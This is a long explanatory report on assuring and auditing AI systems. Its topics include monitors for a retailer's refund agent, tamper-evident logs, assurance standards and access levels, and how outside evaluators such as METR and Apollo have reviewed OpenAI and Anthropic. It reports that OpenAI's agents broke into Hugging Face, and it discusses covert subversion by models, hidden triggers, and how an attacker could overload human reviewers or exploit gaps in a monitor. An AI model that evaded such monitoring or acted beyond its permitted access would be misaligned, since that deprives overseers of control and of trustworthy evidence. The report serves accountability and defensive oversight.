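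Server tools, which the vendor runs, also bypass the retailer's monitor. An agent using the vendor's web search could put a customer's name and complaint into a query. If the retailer runs its own search tool instead, the monitor can check each query before it is sent. Running its own tools takes the retailer more work, and tools that run code also need an isolated environment. Ansari found that only OpenAI, of four large providers, offered such an environment as its own product. A retailer that needs the vendor's tool can only inspect whatever record comes back.

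### The employee who approves everything

The monitor holds large refunds until a staff member approves them. If she approves every one without reading it, the retailer's fifth claim is still true, but the hold no longer protects any money.

An attacker can make careless approval more likely by causing too many cases to be sent to staff. Arunkumar and colleagues set ConfGuard to pass at most 5 per cent of normal cases to a person on average. An attacker who tampered with sensor readings could raise that share to 96 per cent. For a retailer with 1,000 claims a day and five minutes per review, the daily work would rise from about four hours to 80. The staff would have to make customers wait or start approving claims without checking them properly.

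A sudden rise in held cases is at least a sign of an attack, and the retailer can limit the number each customer can cause. It can also give the staff better evidence. Kairos shows its reviewer the original task, the steps so far and where each value came from, which would help a person more than an order number and an amount.

The retailer can measure how attentive its staff are by planting false claims among the real ones. If the staff catch all 60 planted claims, the retailer can be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that they miss less than 5 per cent of false claims. This assumes that the planted claims resemble real fraud and that the staff stay as careful as they were during the test.

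### What a log can prove

Koch and Wellbrock distinguish enforcing a rule from proving later that it was followed. For example, a retailer could block every forbidden refund and still have no way to convince an auditor that it had done so.

The usual evidence is a log, and a *hash chain* makes changes to it detectable. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own content and the hash before it:

hash of entry i = H(content of entry i, hash of entry i − 1)

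If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. An auditor who saved the latest hash last month can recompute the chain up to that point and detect whether any of those entries have since been altered or deleted, a property called *tamper evidence*.

But tamper evidence doesn't show that every event entered the log, or that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If an employee issues a refund directly through the payment company's website, the chain stays intact but has no record of the refund. Ben's refund would appear as a valid return even though nobody had tampered with the log.

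To find missing entries, the auditor needs a second record that someone else keeps. Every outgoing payment on the payment company's statement should match one entry in the retailer's log. Emails and database changes may have no such independent record. Hempel and colleagues say that Kairos produces a complete record because every effect crosses its boundary. That is true only if the boundary has no gaps, so the log can't independently prove that the boundary has none.

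Ansari reports that Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate output. When a customer sends that output back, the vendor's servers can confirm that it came from the model and that nobody has changed it, but an outside party can't use the signatures to verify its origin. Logs of the documents a model retrieved are even weaker, since they aren't tamper-evident and the model writes the citations itself.

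### Controls that depend on an honest operator

Providers already sell many of the controls in this section. Ansari's September 2026 survey covers twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, such as access controls, output filters, usage records and rules on agents' actions. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider runs the underlying technology in production. Two more could reach that stage within about three years, two need further research, and one is speculative. The main APIs do not yet offer some of the mechanisms, including attestation of which model produced a reply.

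Ansari warns that this measures availability and not assurance. A provider may offer a filter or a log that works well for a customer who wants it, but does little to stop someone who wants to get around it. The survey therefore also rates each mechanism against adversaries with different roles and resources. "Deployer" here includes an operator that runs the model on its own servers. The table gives the number of mechanisms, out of twenty, that Ansari rates as adequate:

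| Adversary | Few resources | Moderate resources | Resources of a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

A state that runs a model on its own servers can leave out the filters, usage records and limits that a commercial provider would apply. Of the 20 mechanisms, 17 are inadequate against such a deployer and three give partial protection. These ratings are largely one person's judgment. A second rater checked the readiness scores of seven mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, but the survey reports no such check for the ratings in the table above.

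Ansari also considers people who can retrain a model. They can remove its trained refusals, but a separate filter or policy engine can survive if they don't control it. This supports putting the refund limit in code outside the model, though the limit is only reliable while the people who run that code want it to work.

The retailer has little reason to cheat itself. But a regulator or business partner who relies on its refund limit could read the dozen lines of code, agree that the rule is right, and still need evidence that the retailer runs that code on every payment, including after their review ends.

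## What an assurance opinion can say

A business partner who cannot inspect the retailer's refund agent can ask for a report from an independent reviewer who has inspected it. Such reports go by several names, which people often use interchangeably, although what the reviewer vouches for differs between them.

An *evaluation* is a measurement. If a reviewer sends the agent 3,000 refund requests and counts two wrong refunds, the count is the result, and readers have to decide for themselves what it means.

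An *audit* checks claims against criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to establish whether its statements are accurate, whether it meets the applicable standards, or both. To audit the refund agent, an auditor would need the retailer's claim about wrong refunds and the written policy that defines a wrong refund.

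*Certification* is a formal decision that a product or organisation meets a published standard. The holder can usually display the certificate as long as it keeps meeting the standard.

An *assurance opinion* is a reviewer's signed conclusion about a claim, with a statement of how confident the reviewer is in it. An audit may draw on many evaluations and normally ends with an assurance opinion.

AI companies often prefer the looser term "third-party assessment". Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), says these assessments may help to confirm safety claims or build confidence in them. Readers of an assessment should check whether the reviewer reached a conclusion or only reported results. Accountants call work of the second kind an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The reviewer carries out steps agreed with the client and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion.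 A report that only lists a model's test scores is closer to this than to an audit.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is accountants' main international standard for reviews of anything other than past financial statements. Reviewers who aren't accountants, including AI evaluators, may use the standard and its wording only if they follow rules on independence, ethics and quality control that are at least as demanding as the accountants' own.

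The standard offers two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the reviewer reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the retailer's claim is correct in all material respects." An error is *material* if it is large enough to matter to the people who rely on the claim. For *limited assurance*, the reviewer does less work, accepts a higher risk and states the conclusion negatively. The customary wording, according to a guide by Ciferi, is that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the claim is materially wrong.

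Suppose the claim is that the agent pays no refund above 200 dollars without approval. For limited assurance, a reviewer might ask the retailer's engineers how the monitor works and check that the monthly refund totals look plausible. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer would probably read the code, try to push forbidden refunds through it, and match the payment company's statement against the log.

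Even reasonable assurance is not certainty. Reviewers test samples, rely on judgment, and often have evidence that is persuasive without being conclusive. The IAASB divides the risk of wrongly approving a claim into three parts:

- *inherent risk*, the chance that the claim would be wrong if nobody checked it
- *control risk*, the chance that the organisation's own checks would miss the error
- *detection risk*, the chance that the reviewer would miss it too

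Auditing textbooks often multiply the three risks. If the retailer's inherent risk is 20 per cent, its control risk 50 per cent and the reviewer's detection risk 30 per cent, the chance of a clean opinion on a wrong claim is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3 per cent. The IAASB regards these risks as a matter of judgment and doubts that anyone can measure them precisely, but the multiplication shows how the reviewer's work, which affects only the detection risk, changes the total. For an arbitrary secret trigger in the model, testing through an API leaves the detection risk at nearly 100 per cent, so the total stays near 10 per cent however long the testing goes on. A reviewer in that position has no basis for either level of assurance.

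### What the negative wording commits a reviewer to

Under the standard, the phrase "nothing has come to our attention" commits the reviewer to more than it may suggest. The reviewer must have planned enough work to raise readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount, weighed evidence both for and against the claim, and found no reason to think the claim materially wrong. A reviewer who noticed a pattern of wrong refunds and didn't disclose it would have signed a false report.

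But the phrase doesn't commit the reviewer to saying the claim is true, and a reviewer who checks very little can honestly report finding nothing. The standard therefore requires a limited assurance report to summarise the work done. The report must also state that the work was less extensive than for reasonable assurance, and that the level of assurance is "substantially lower". The summary matters because, according to the IAASB, limited assurance can be anything from just above trivial to just below reasonable.

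Both levels of assurance need suitable criteria, and criteria that are unsuitable for one are unsuitable for the other. A vague claim such as "the model is safe" therefore can't be assured even at the lower level until somebody says what would count as unsafe.

A reviewer who can't get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion (accept the claim "except for" some matter), disclaim any conclusion, or withdraw. If the evidence shows that the claim is wrong, the reviewer must qualify the conclusion or, if the error is serious and widespread enough, reject the claim.

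The standard also allows separate conclusions, at different levels of assurance, on different aspects of the same subject. For the retailer, one report could give reasonable assurance on the refund limit, which a reviewer can check in code; limited assurance on the rate of wrong refunds; and no conclusion on hidden behaviour.

Most accountants would need help from technical experts to produce such a report. They can use this help, but a report that mentions the experts must not suggest that the accountant is any less responsible for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) has amended the standard's provisions on outside experts for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

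### Four levels for AI companies

Under ISAE 3000, reviewers judge how much evidence is enough. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that tie a reviewer's conclusion more closely to the access and time the reviewer had. They designed the levels for companies that build the most capable closed-weight models.

| Level | Access | Duration | What auditors take on trust | Example of a permitted conclusion |
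|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions of the model, its reasoning and its token scores, with safety filters on or off; some documents and staff interviews | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | In three weeks of API testing, the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use, safety documents, and interviews across departments | Months at least | That the areas sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them | The auditors reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure this time |
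| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Several years | That the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, inspection of hardware, and short-notice visits by several independent teams | Continuous | Almost nothing the company says; only that nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat | The company kept to agreed restrictions on training, even allowing for attempts at evasion |

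The kind of conclusion auditors can give depends on the assurance level. At AAL-1, they report what they did not find, much as in ISAE's negative wording. At AAL-2, they can confirm particular facts about what the company did. They need at least AAL-3 to say that something did not happen anywhere in the company. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors may well catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud.

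Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become achievable by the middle of the year, and recommended it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible, but thought AAL-3 could be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain from more demand for audits, but they acknowledge that an engagement at AAL-1, the lowest level, would not qualify as an audit by the standards of some other industries.

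Even the lowest level is far beyond the retailer's budget. Brundage and colleagues give rough cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. They expect customers to rely on shared audits of the vendor. They also argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model. That argument is right for most of the retailer's claims but too strong for the refund limit, which holds whatever the model does.

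An audit can also mislead even if it is correct about everything it examined. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe several ways it happens. An auditor may examine a company's best-behaved product but not a riskier internal version. An auditor may also approve components that are each safe alone but unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may help with them once it controls a chain of tools. A thorough study of a vendor's public API would likewise miss weak protection of the model's weights.

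AAL-1 and the lower level of assurance in ISAE 3000 are both called "limited assurance", but they are not interchangeable. ISAE 3000 sets out how a reviewer plans the work and words the conclusion, whatever the subject. AAL-1 describes the typical access and effort for reviewing one kind of company. A review could match AAL-1's access without meeting ISAE 3000's rules on independence. The retailer could also get ISAE 3000 limited assurance on its refund agent from a reviewer with none of AAL-1's special access.

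### Access levels and the European code

Charnock and colleagues also propose a scale, but theirs grades only what an evaluator receives:

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries to several versions, including one without safety training; reasoning traces; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, token probabilities | Activations, gradients and full control of fine-tuning |
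| Information | System prompt, topics excluded from training, summary statements about internal tests, and details of the safety filters | Detailed methods of internal tests and settings used in deployment | Full internal reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| When it might suit | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk | A large jump in capability | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

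Access levels don't measure assurance. An evaluator with AL3 access who runs only one standard benchmark learns little, and a report that lists only "white-box access" doesn't show whether anyone used it. The scales also define their levels differently. Brundage and colleagues include token scores in AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues reserve them for AL2.

The European Union's code of practice requires vendors to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues say the code recognises three standards for what is appropriate. They match best practice to their level AL1, the state of the art to AL2, and more innovative processes to AL3. They treat AL1 as the minimum that vendors who signed the code must provide.

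This is an interpretation that rests partly on inference. For example, Charnock and colleagues report that the code requires vendors to give evaluators the least restricted versions of a model, with its reasoning, when the evaluators monitor it after release. They infer that evaluators should probably get the same access before release, since the security risks and costs are similar. The argument is sensible, but a vendor could answer that the drafters would have included the requirement for both stages if they had wanted it to apply to both. Charnock and colleagues also say that the code leaves room for disagreement and that following best practice doesn't guarantee compliance.

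If they are right, the week or less that some evaluators have had with a new model is too short even for AL1. But a vendor may keep changing the model during the 20 days before release, so a longer test may produce findings about a version that nobody will use. Deeper access can partly make up for a short test because token probabilities give a precise estimate from fewer samples.

AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristic they are evaluating, and recommends that they also see system prompts, internal test results and known weaknesses where relevant. According to Brundage and colleagues, it also requires that evaluators' payment not depend on the result, that they disclose conflicts of interest,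 including financial dependence on the company, and that they be free to choose their methods.

Charnock and colleagues complain that neither the code nor AEF-1 specifies concretely which kind of access an evaluator needs and when. But any fixed list would soon go out of date, and AEF-1's test has the advantage of starting from the claim under review. For example, a reviewer can check the retailer's refund rate without gradients, but looking for a secret trigger takes more access than AL1 offers.

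### Two drafts of one opinion

Suppose the retailer hires reviewers to test its agent through the vendor's API for two weeks. A bad opinion might read:

> We have audited the AI model behind the retailer's refund agent and certify that it is safe and accurate. After extensive testing, we confirm that it wrongly grants fewer than one in 1,000 refund requests, cannot break into computer systems and has no hidden behaviour.

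A defensible one is longer and claims much less:

> The retailer states that its agent wrongly grants a refund in fewer than one in 1,000 refund requests, judged by its refund policy of 1 August 2026. We give limited assurance on that statement only. From 7 to 18 September 2026 we tested the agent using the model labelled M-3 at temperature 0.2, system prompt 12, and the live product's tools connected to a test ledger. We sent it 4,800 requests, chosen at random from the August refund requests that the retailer gave us. Two people shared the grading. We had decided beforehand to accept at most one wrong refund, and we found one. We relied on the retailer's word that it gave us all its August refund requests and on the vendor's word that it did not change the model during our tests. We did not examine the weights or training data, search for hidden triggers, test how the agent handles customers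 who repeatedly try to cheat, or assess whether the model can break into computer systems. Based on this work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the retailer's statement is materially wrong. Our work was less extensive than reasonable assurance requires, and it provides substantially less assurance. This opinion lapses if the model, its settings, the system prompt, the tools or the refund policy changes, and in any case on 18 December 2026.

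The corrections are as follows:

1. *Claim*: The word "safe" has gone because nobody had defined it, and "certify" because there was no published standard to certify against. The statements about break-ins and hidden behaviour have gone because two weeks of refund requests can't support them. The remaining claim is about the agent and not the model.
2. *Version and settings*: A reader can now compare the tested configuration with the one in use. The label M-3 is only text that the vendor's server returns, so the reviewers say that they tested "the model labelled M-3".
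3. *Period*: The dates show which events the tests could have caught. If the vendor's servers developed a fault on 25 September, readers will know that the reviewers had already finished.
4. *Methods*: "Extensive testing" could mean anything. The new draft gives the number of requests, how the reviewers chose them, who graded the replies, and a pass mark set in advance. One wrong refund in 4,800 keeps the 95 per cent upper bound just below one in 1,000, so the reviewers can report the failure and still find no reason to doubt the claim.
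5. *Matters taken on trust*: If the retailer had left its most difficult messages out of the August file, the result would be too favourable. Under ISAE 3000, a reviewer who relies on such statements must ask whether they fit the other evidence, and whether the people making them can be expected to know. A salesperson at the vendor may have no idea whether an engineer changed something on the servers.
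6. *Exclusions*: Readers tend to assume that a reviewer looked at anything important, so the opinion lists what the reviewers left out. Brundage and colleagues also want the reason for each exclusion, such as a lack of money or a refusal of access. A topic that both sides left out from the start needs only a mention. If the vendor refused something the reviewers needed for their conclusion, they would have to qualify or disclaim it.

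The statistics might have supported a stronger opinion. For reasonable assurance, the reviewers would have had to draw the sample from the retailer's database themselves, measure how often their graders missed a wrong refund, and compare replies to the same private questions on the first and last days. They could then perhaps have written that, in their opinion, the claim was correct for that configuration and period.

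Reviewers with only two weeks also have to choose what to examine. According to the UK AI Security Institute, its French counterpart recommends starting from the decision that the results will inform. The retailer is deciding whether to let the agent pay customers, so the reviewers have good reason to spend the two weeks on wrong refunds. The UK institute also describes a Canadian proposal that evaluators disclose their purpose and methods but withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil later tests. The refund reviewers could follow it by describing how they chose their requests without publishing the requests.

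### When findings expire

An ordinary assurance report describes the past. Under ISAE 3000, the reviewer considers events up to the date of the report and has no duty to keep testing or to look for new facts afterwards. If the reviewer later learns of a fact that might have changed the conclusion, the reviewer must respond appropriately.

That works for last year's accounts, which don't change, but Brundage and colleagues point out that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lose its status automatically if any of them stops holding. Other industries have similar rules. Organisations with an information-security certificate must maintain their controls continuously, and an aviation organisation must apply to amend its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

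How often something needs checking depends on how quickly it changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest an in-depth review of slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as API behaviour.

The retailer edits its system prompt every week, so under the draft above its opinion would lapse almost at once. The retailer could freeze the prompt for three months, or it could agree with the reviewers beforehand on which edits are too small to matter, such as new opening hours, and rerun an agreed set of tests after any larger one. That threshold is hard to set, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new review.

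The retailer can check for unannounced updates by comparing the endpoint's replies with saved ones every week. If a comparison raises an alarm, the opinion should be suspended while someone repeats the test, and it should end only if the change is confirmed.

### Do limited reviews create false confidence?

Critics of limited reviews can argue that careful wording protects the reviewer more than the reader. A customer who hears that independent experts found nothing wrong with a model will conclude that it is safe. The company pays for the review and chooses which sentence to quote, and few people open the document that lists the exclusions. On this view, a weak review may be worse than none, because people are at least careful with a system they know nobody has checked.

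Brundage and colleagues reply that explicit assurance levels let people see how far they can rely on a result and which assumptions remain untested. The IAASB similarly requires a limited assurance report to state that the level of assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

Labels may not be enough. The Accountant reported that when the IAASB revised the standard, the board also planned guidance to help readers understand the two levels of assurance. The board evidently thought readers needed help, though this doesn't show how many misunderstood. The Llama 4 episode on LMArena is more direct evidence, since many readers misunderstood the entry's score even though its name included the word "Experimental".

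Before Enron collapsed in 2001, one of the world's largest audit firms had given its accounts clean opinions at the higher level of assurance. So choosing a higher level of assurance than a limited review doesn't necessarily prevent false confidence. After Enron and similar scandals, the United States created a public board to oversee auditors. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They want the AI field to make progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

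They also cite research in favour of disclosure. Audits may improve when the terms of the engagement are public, and results have improved where lead auditors had to sign their findings. But these studies concern the quality of the auditors' work, not what readers of a limited opinion go on to believe, which is the point in dispute. An experiment could test this fairly cheaply by giving some people the first draft of the refund opinion and others the second, then asking both groups whether the agent could help someone break into a computer.

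Until somebody runs such an experiment, it seems safest to assume that most people will see only one sentence of any opinion. Reviewers can therefore put the main limits in the conclusion: "In tests of one configuration in September 2026, nothing came to our attention to contradict the retailer's stated rate of wrong refunds." They can also restrict who may use the report. The retailer could still advertise that experts had "independently reviewed" its agent, so the contract should let the reviewers approve any public summary of their findings.

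## What reviewers of AI companies have been allowed to see and publish

The refund agent's reviewers can ask for a contract that lets them approve any public summary of their work. In most reviews of large AI companies, by contrast, the company has decided what the reviewer may see and has often had a say in what the reviewer may publish.

### A report that needed OpenAI's approval

METR disclosed at the top of its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. METR adds in a footnote that the two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR says it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone as a result.

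Under the contract, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it also calls the arrangement an excellent step forward.

OpenAI could well have had reason to use this right, because METR's judgment of the model rested partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores had been alarming and still confidential, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing a warning based on them.

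A company's right to block publication doesn't make a published conclusion less reliable, as long as the reviewer reached it honestly. But when no report appears, the public can't tell whether nobody reviewed the model or the company blocked the report. A company that commissioned five reviews and blocked the two worst would also look safer than it is.

Other agreements have given the company less control. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that when METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and after the companies approved which non-public facts it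 could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

In another project, three research groups, including METR, studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude. Anthropic limited its contractual review rights to users' privacy, information that could aid misuse, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Accuracy is the most open to broad interpretation, because a company that dislikes a finding can usually claim that some part of it is inaccurate.

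Reviewers who depend on a company for access can still publish harsh findings. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. For the earliest review, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that drew on this private evidence.

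In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's section on automated AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and said that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access five months later.

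### Six days and three weeks inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reports that they had planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits, because the researchers noticed gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

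The reviewers had far too much material to read. According to their report, as quoted by Mother Jones, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting reviewers after serious incidents had shaped their decisions on drafting, editing and redaction, though no contract required this. A reviewer that hopes for more access, for itself or for others, has a reason to soften its report even when the company doesn't ask it to.

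METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, the system meant to catch misbehaviour by the company's own AI agents. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation examined internal code and documents and talked to some technical staff. According to Reuters, OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

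METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system and gave the company a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, an arrangement the reviewers had accepted beforehand. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports their explanation that the pilot was never meant to make the system fully transparent to the public. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose those redactions. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told Reuters that its evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The pilot was an exception to that practice, and the reviewers said they expected more transparency in future.

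OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified the fixes, which would have required new tests on the repaired system. The pilot also covered the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. By October, the findings were therefore evidence about the monitoring in July but supported very little about the monitoring in use at that point.

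### Anthropic's three tiers

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. He wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". Two people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

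The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to their rivals. They considered having employees watch the embedded evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, but the best explanation of why a model cheats may be a valuable secret about how the company trained it, and a reviewer who has to leave that out can't explain the cheating they report.

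On 15 October, Anthropic announced a scheme with three tiers, as described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*:

- *Narrow reviews*: The evaluator investigates a limited question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio has this access for its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
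- *Broader reviews*: The evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly dispute.
- *Employee-like access*: The evaluator works inside the company, with publication rights similar to those for broader reviews. Only METR has this access so far.

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture.

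Anthropic's agreement with METR doesn't let the company veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol instead depended on an informal understanding that OpenAI would not interfere.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the supervision of large banks, which have government examiners permanently on site. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to Anthropic, because it chose METR and decided what METR could see, while a bank can't choose its examiners or set their terms.

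The scheme may also make new reviewers more cautious. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after the current review, so SecureBio's chances of getting them depend partly on the company it is reviewing. Anthropic says it has a lower tier because new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship. Even if so, readers need to know which tier a report came from before they treat it as independent.

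The table compares METR's work with that of Faculty, a specialist business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator in September.

| Review | What the reviewers examined | Access | Who paid | Company's power over the text | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | One model's abilities | API, raw reasoning, and information from OpenAI | No fee to METR | Approval of the whole post | The model could not fully automate AI research, though METR had no reliable time horizon |
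| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | One incident, in six days on site | Transcripts, with gaps until the last visit | No fee to METR | Redaction and comments | An account of the incident, based partly on analysis by AI agents |
| Monitoring pilot, July–August 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, for three weeks | Code, documents and some staff | No fee to METR | Redactions that the reviewers could not independently disclose | The monitoring had weaknesses in July |
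| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | One model's ability to speed up AI research, for ten business days | The model before release | No fee to METR | Could edit, but METR approved the final text | Findings about AI research and none about alignment |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Close to that of its risk-assessment staff | METR's own funds, under the plan announced in September | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute | Claims about how the company works, outside the areas that are off limits |
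| Faculty at Anthropic, announced September 2026 | Anthropic's models and their safeguards | "Comparable to an employee's" | Anthropic | Not settled when announced | Claims about the models' behaviour, subject to Faculty's commercial ties |

METR states in *Featured Research* on its website that it accepts no compensation for this work, although companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access and tokens.

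### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research lab that studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the internal workings of models). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcements at length on his blog, thezvi.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, with possible redactions |
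| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader review of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027; no public results about internal-only models |
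| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish some |

Apollo's task is the most clearly defined. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert action against their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests designed to provoke subversion do not produce it.
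3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

The third claim, that "models have not attempted subversion", is the hardest kind for a reviewer to confirm because it asserts that something never happened. Apollo will see training data, records of flagged behaviour and the monitoring systems, and can query unfinished versions of a model. But its access covers only the agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. If Apollo finds no attempts at subversion, it will be able to say so only for the models and months whose records it saw, which is a narrower finding than the claim itself.

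The agreement protects Apollo's conclusions from redaction better than the evidence for them. OpenAI can't withhold or redact information simply because it is unfavourable, but it can redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects the conclusion and how far readers can check it. Some readers will therefore have to trust Apollo's finding without seeing all the evidence, much as they would otherwise have had to trust OpenAI.

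### When OpenAI declines to confirm what an employee said

Under the agreement, Apollo can publish what its reviewers learn from talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that one of the monitors was switched off for a week in September. This bears directly on the third claim, because nobody would have recorded an attempt at subversion that the monitor missed. There are three possible outcomes:

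- *Independent evidence*: Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's logs. It can then publish the finding, subject to redaction, and limit its conclusion to the weeks in which the monitor was running.
- *Attestation*: The logs are unclear, but OpenAI formally confirms the engineer's account. Apollo can publish it, and readers know that it depends on OpenAI's statement.
- *Refusal*: The logs are unclear and OpenAI declines. Apollo can't publish what the engineer said. It can report that OpenAI declined an attestation relevant to the third claim, and that it therefore can't reach a full conclusion on that claim.

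The rule has a sensible purpose, because an engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, and a formal attestation obliges the company to check. But if OpenAI declines to attest to a statement, outsiders can't tell whether the statement is false, whether it is true and embarrassing, or whether nobody can establish the facts.

A careful reviewer would therefore treat a refusal as missing evidence and narrow the conclusion, much as an accountant must qualify or disclaim an opinion when a client withholds something important. It would be worst to omit the engineer's remark and report that the available records showed no problem. Apollo can avoid this because it has the right to mention refusals, but only if it mentions every one.

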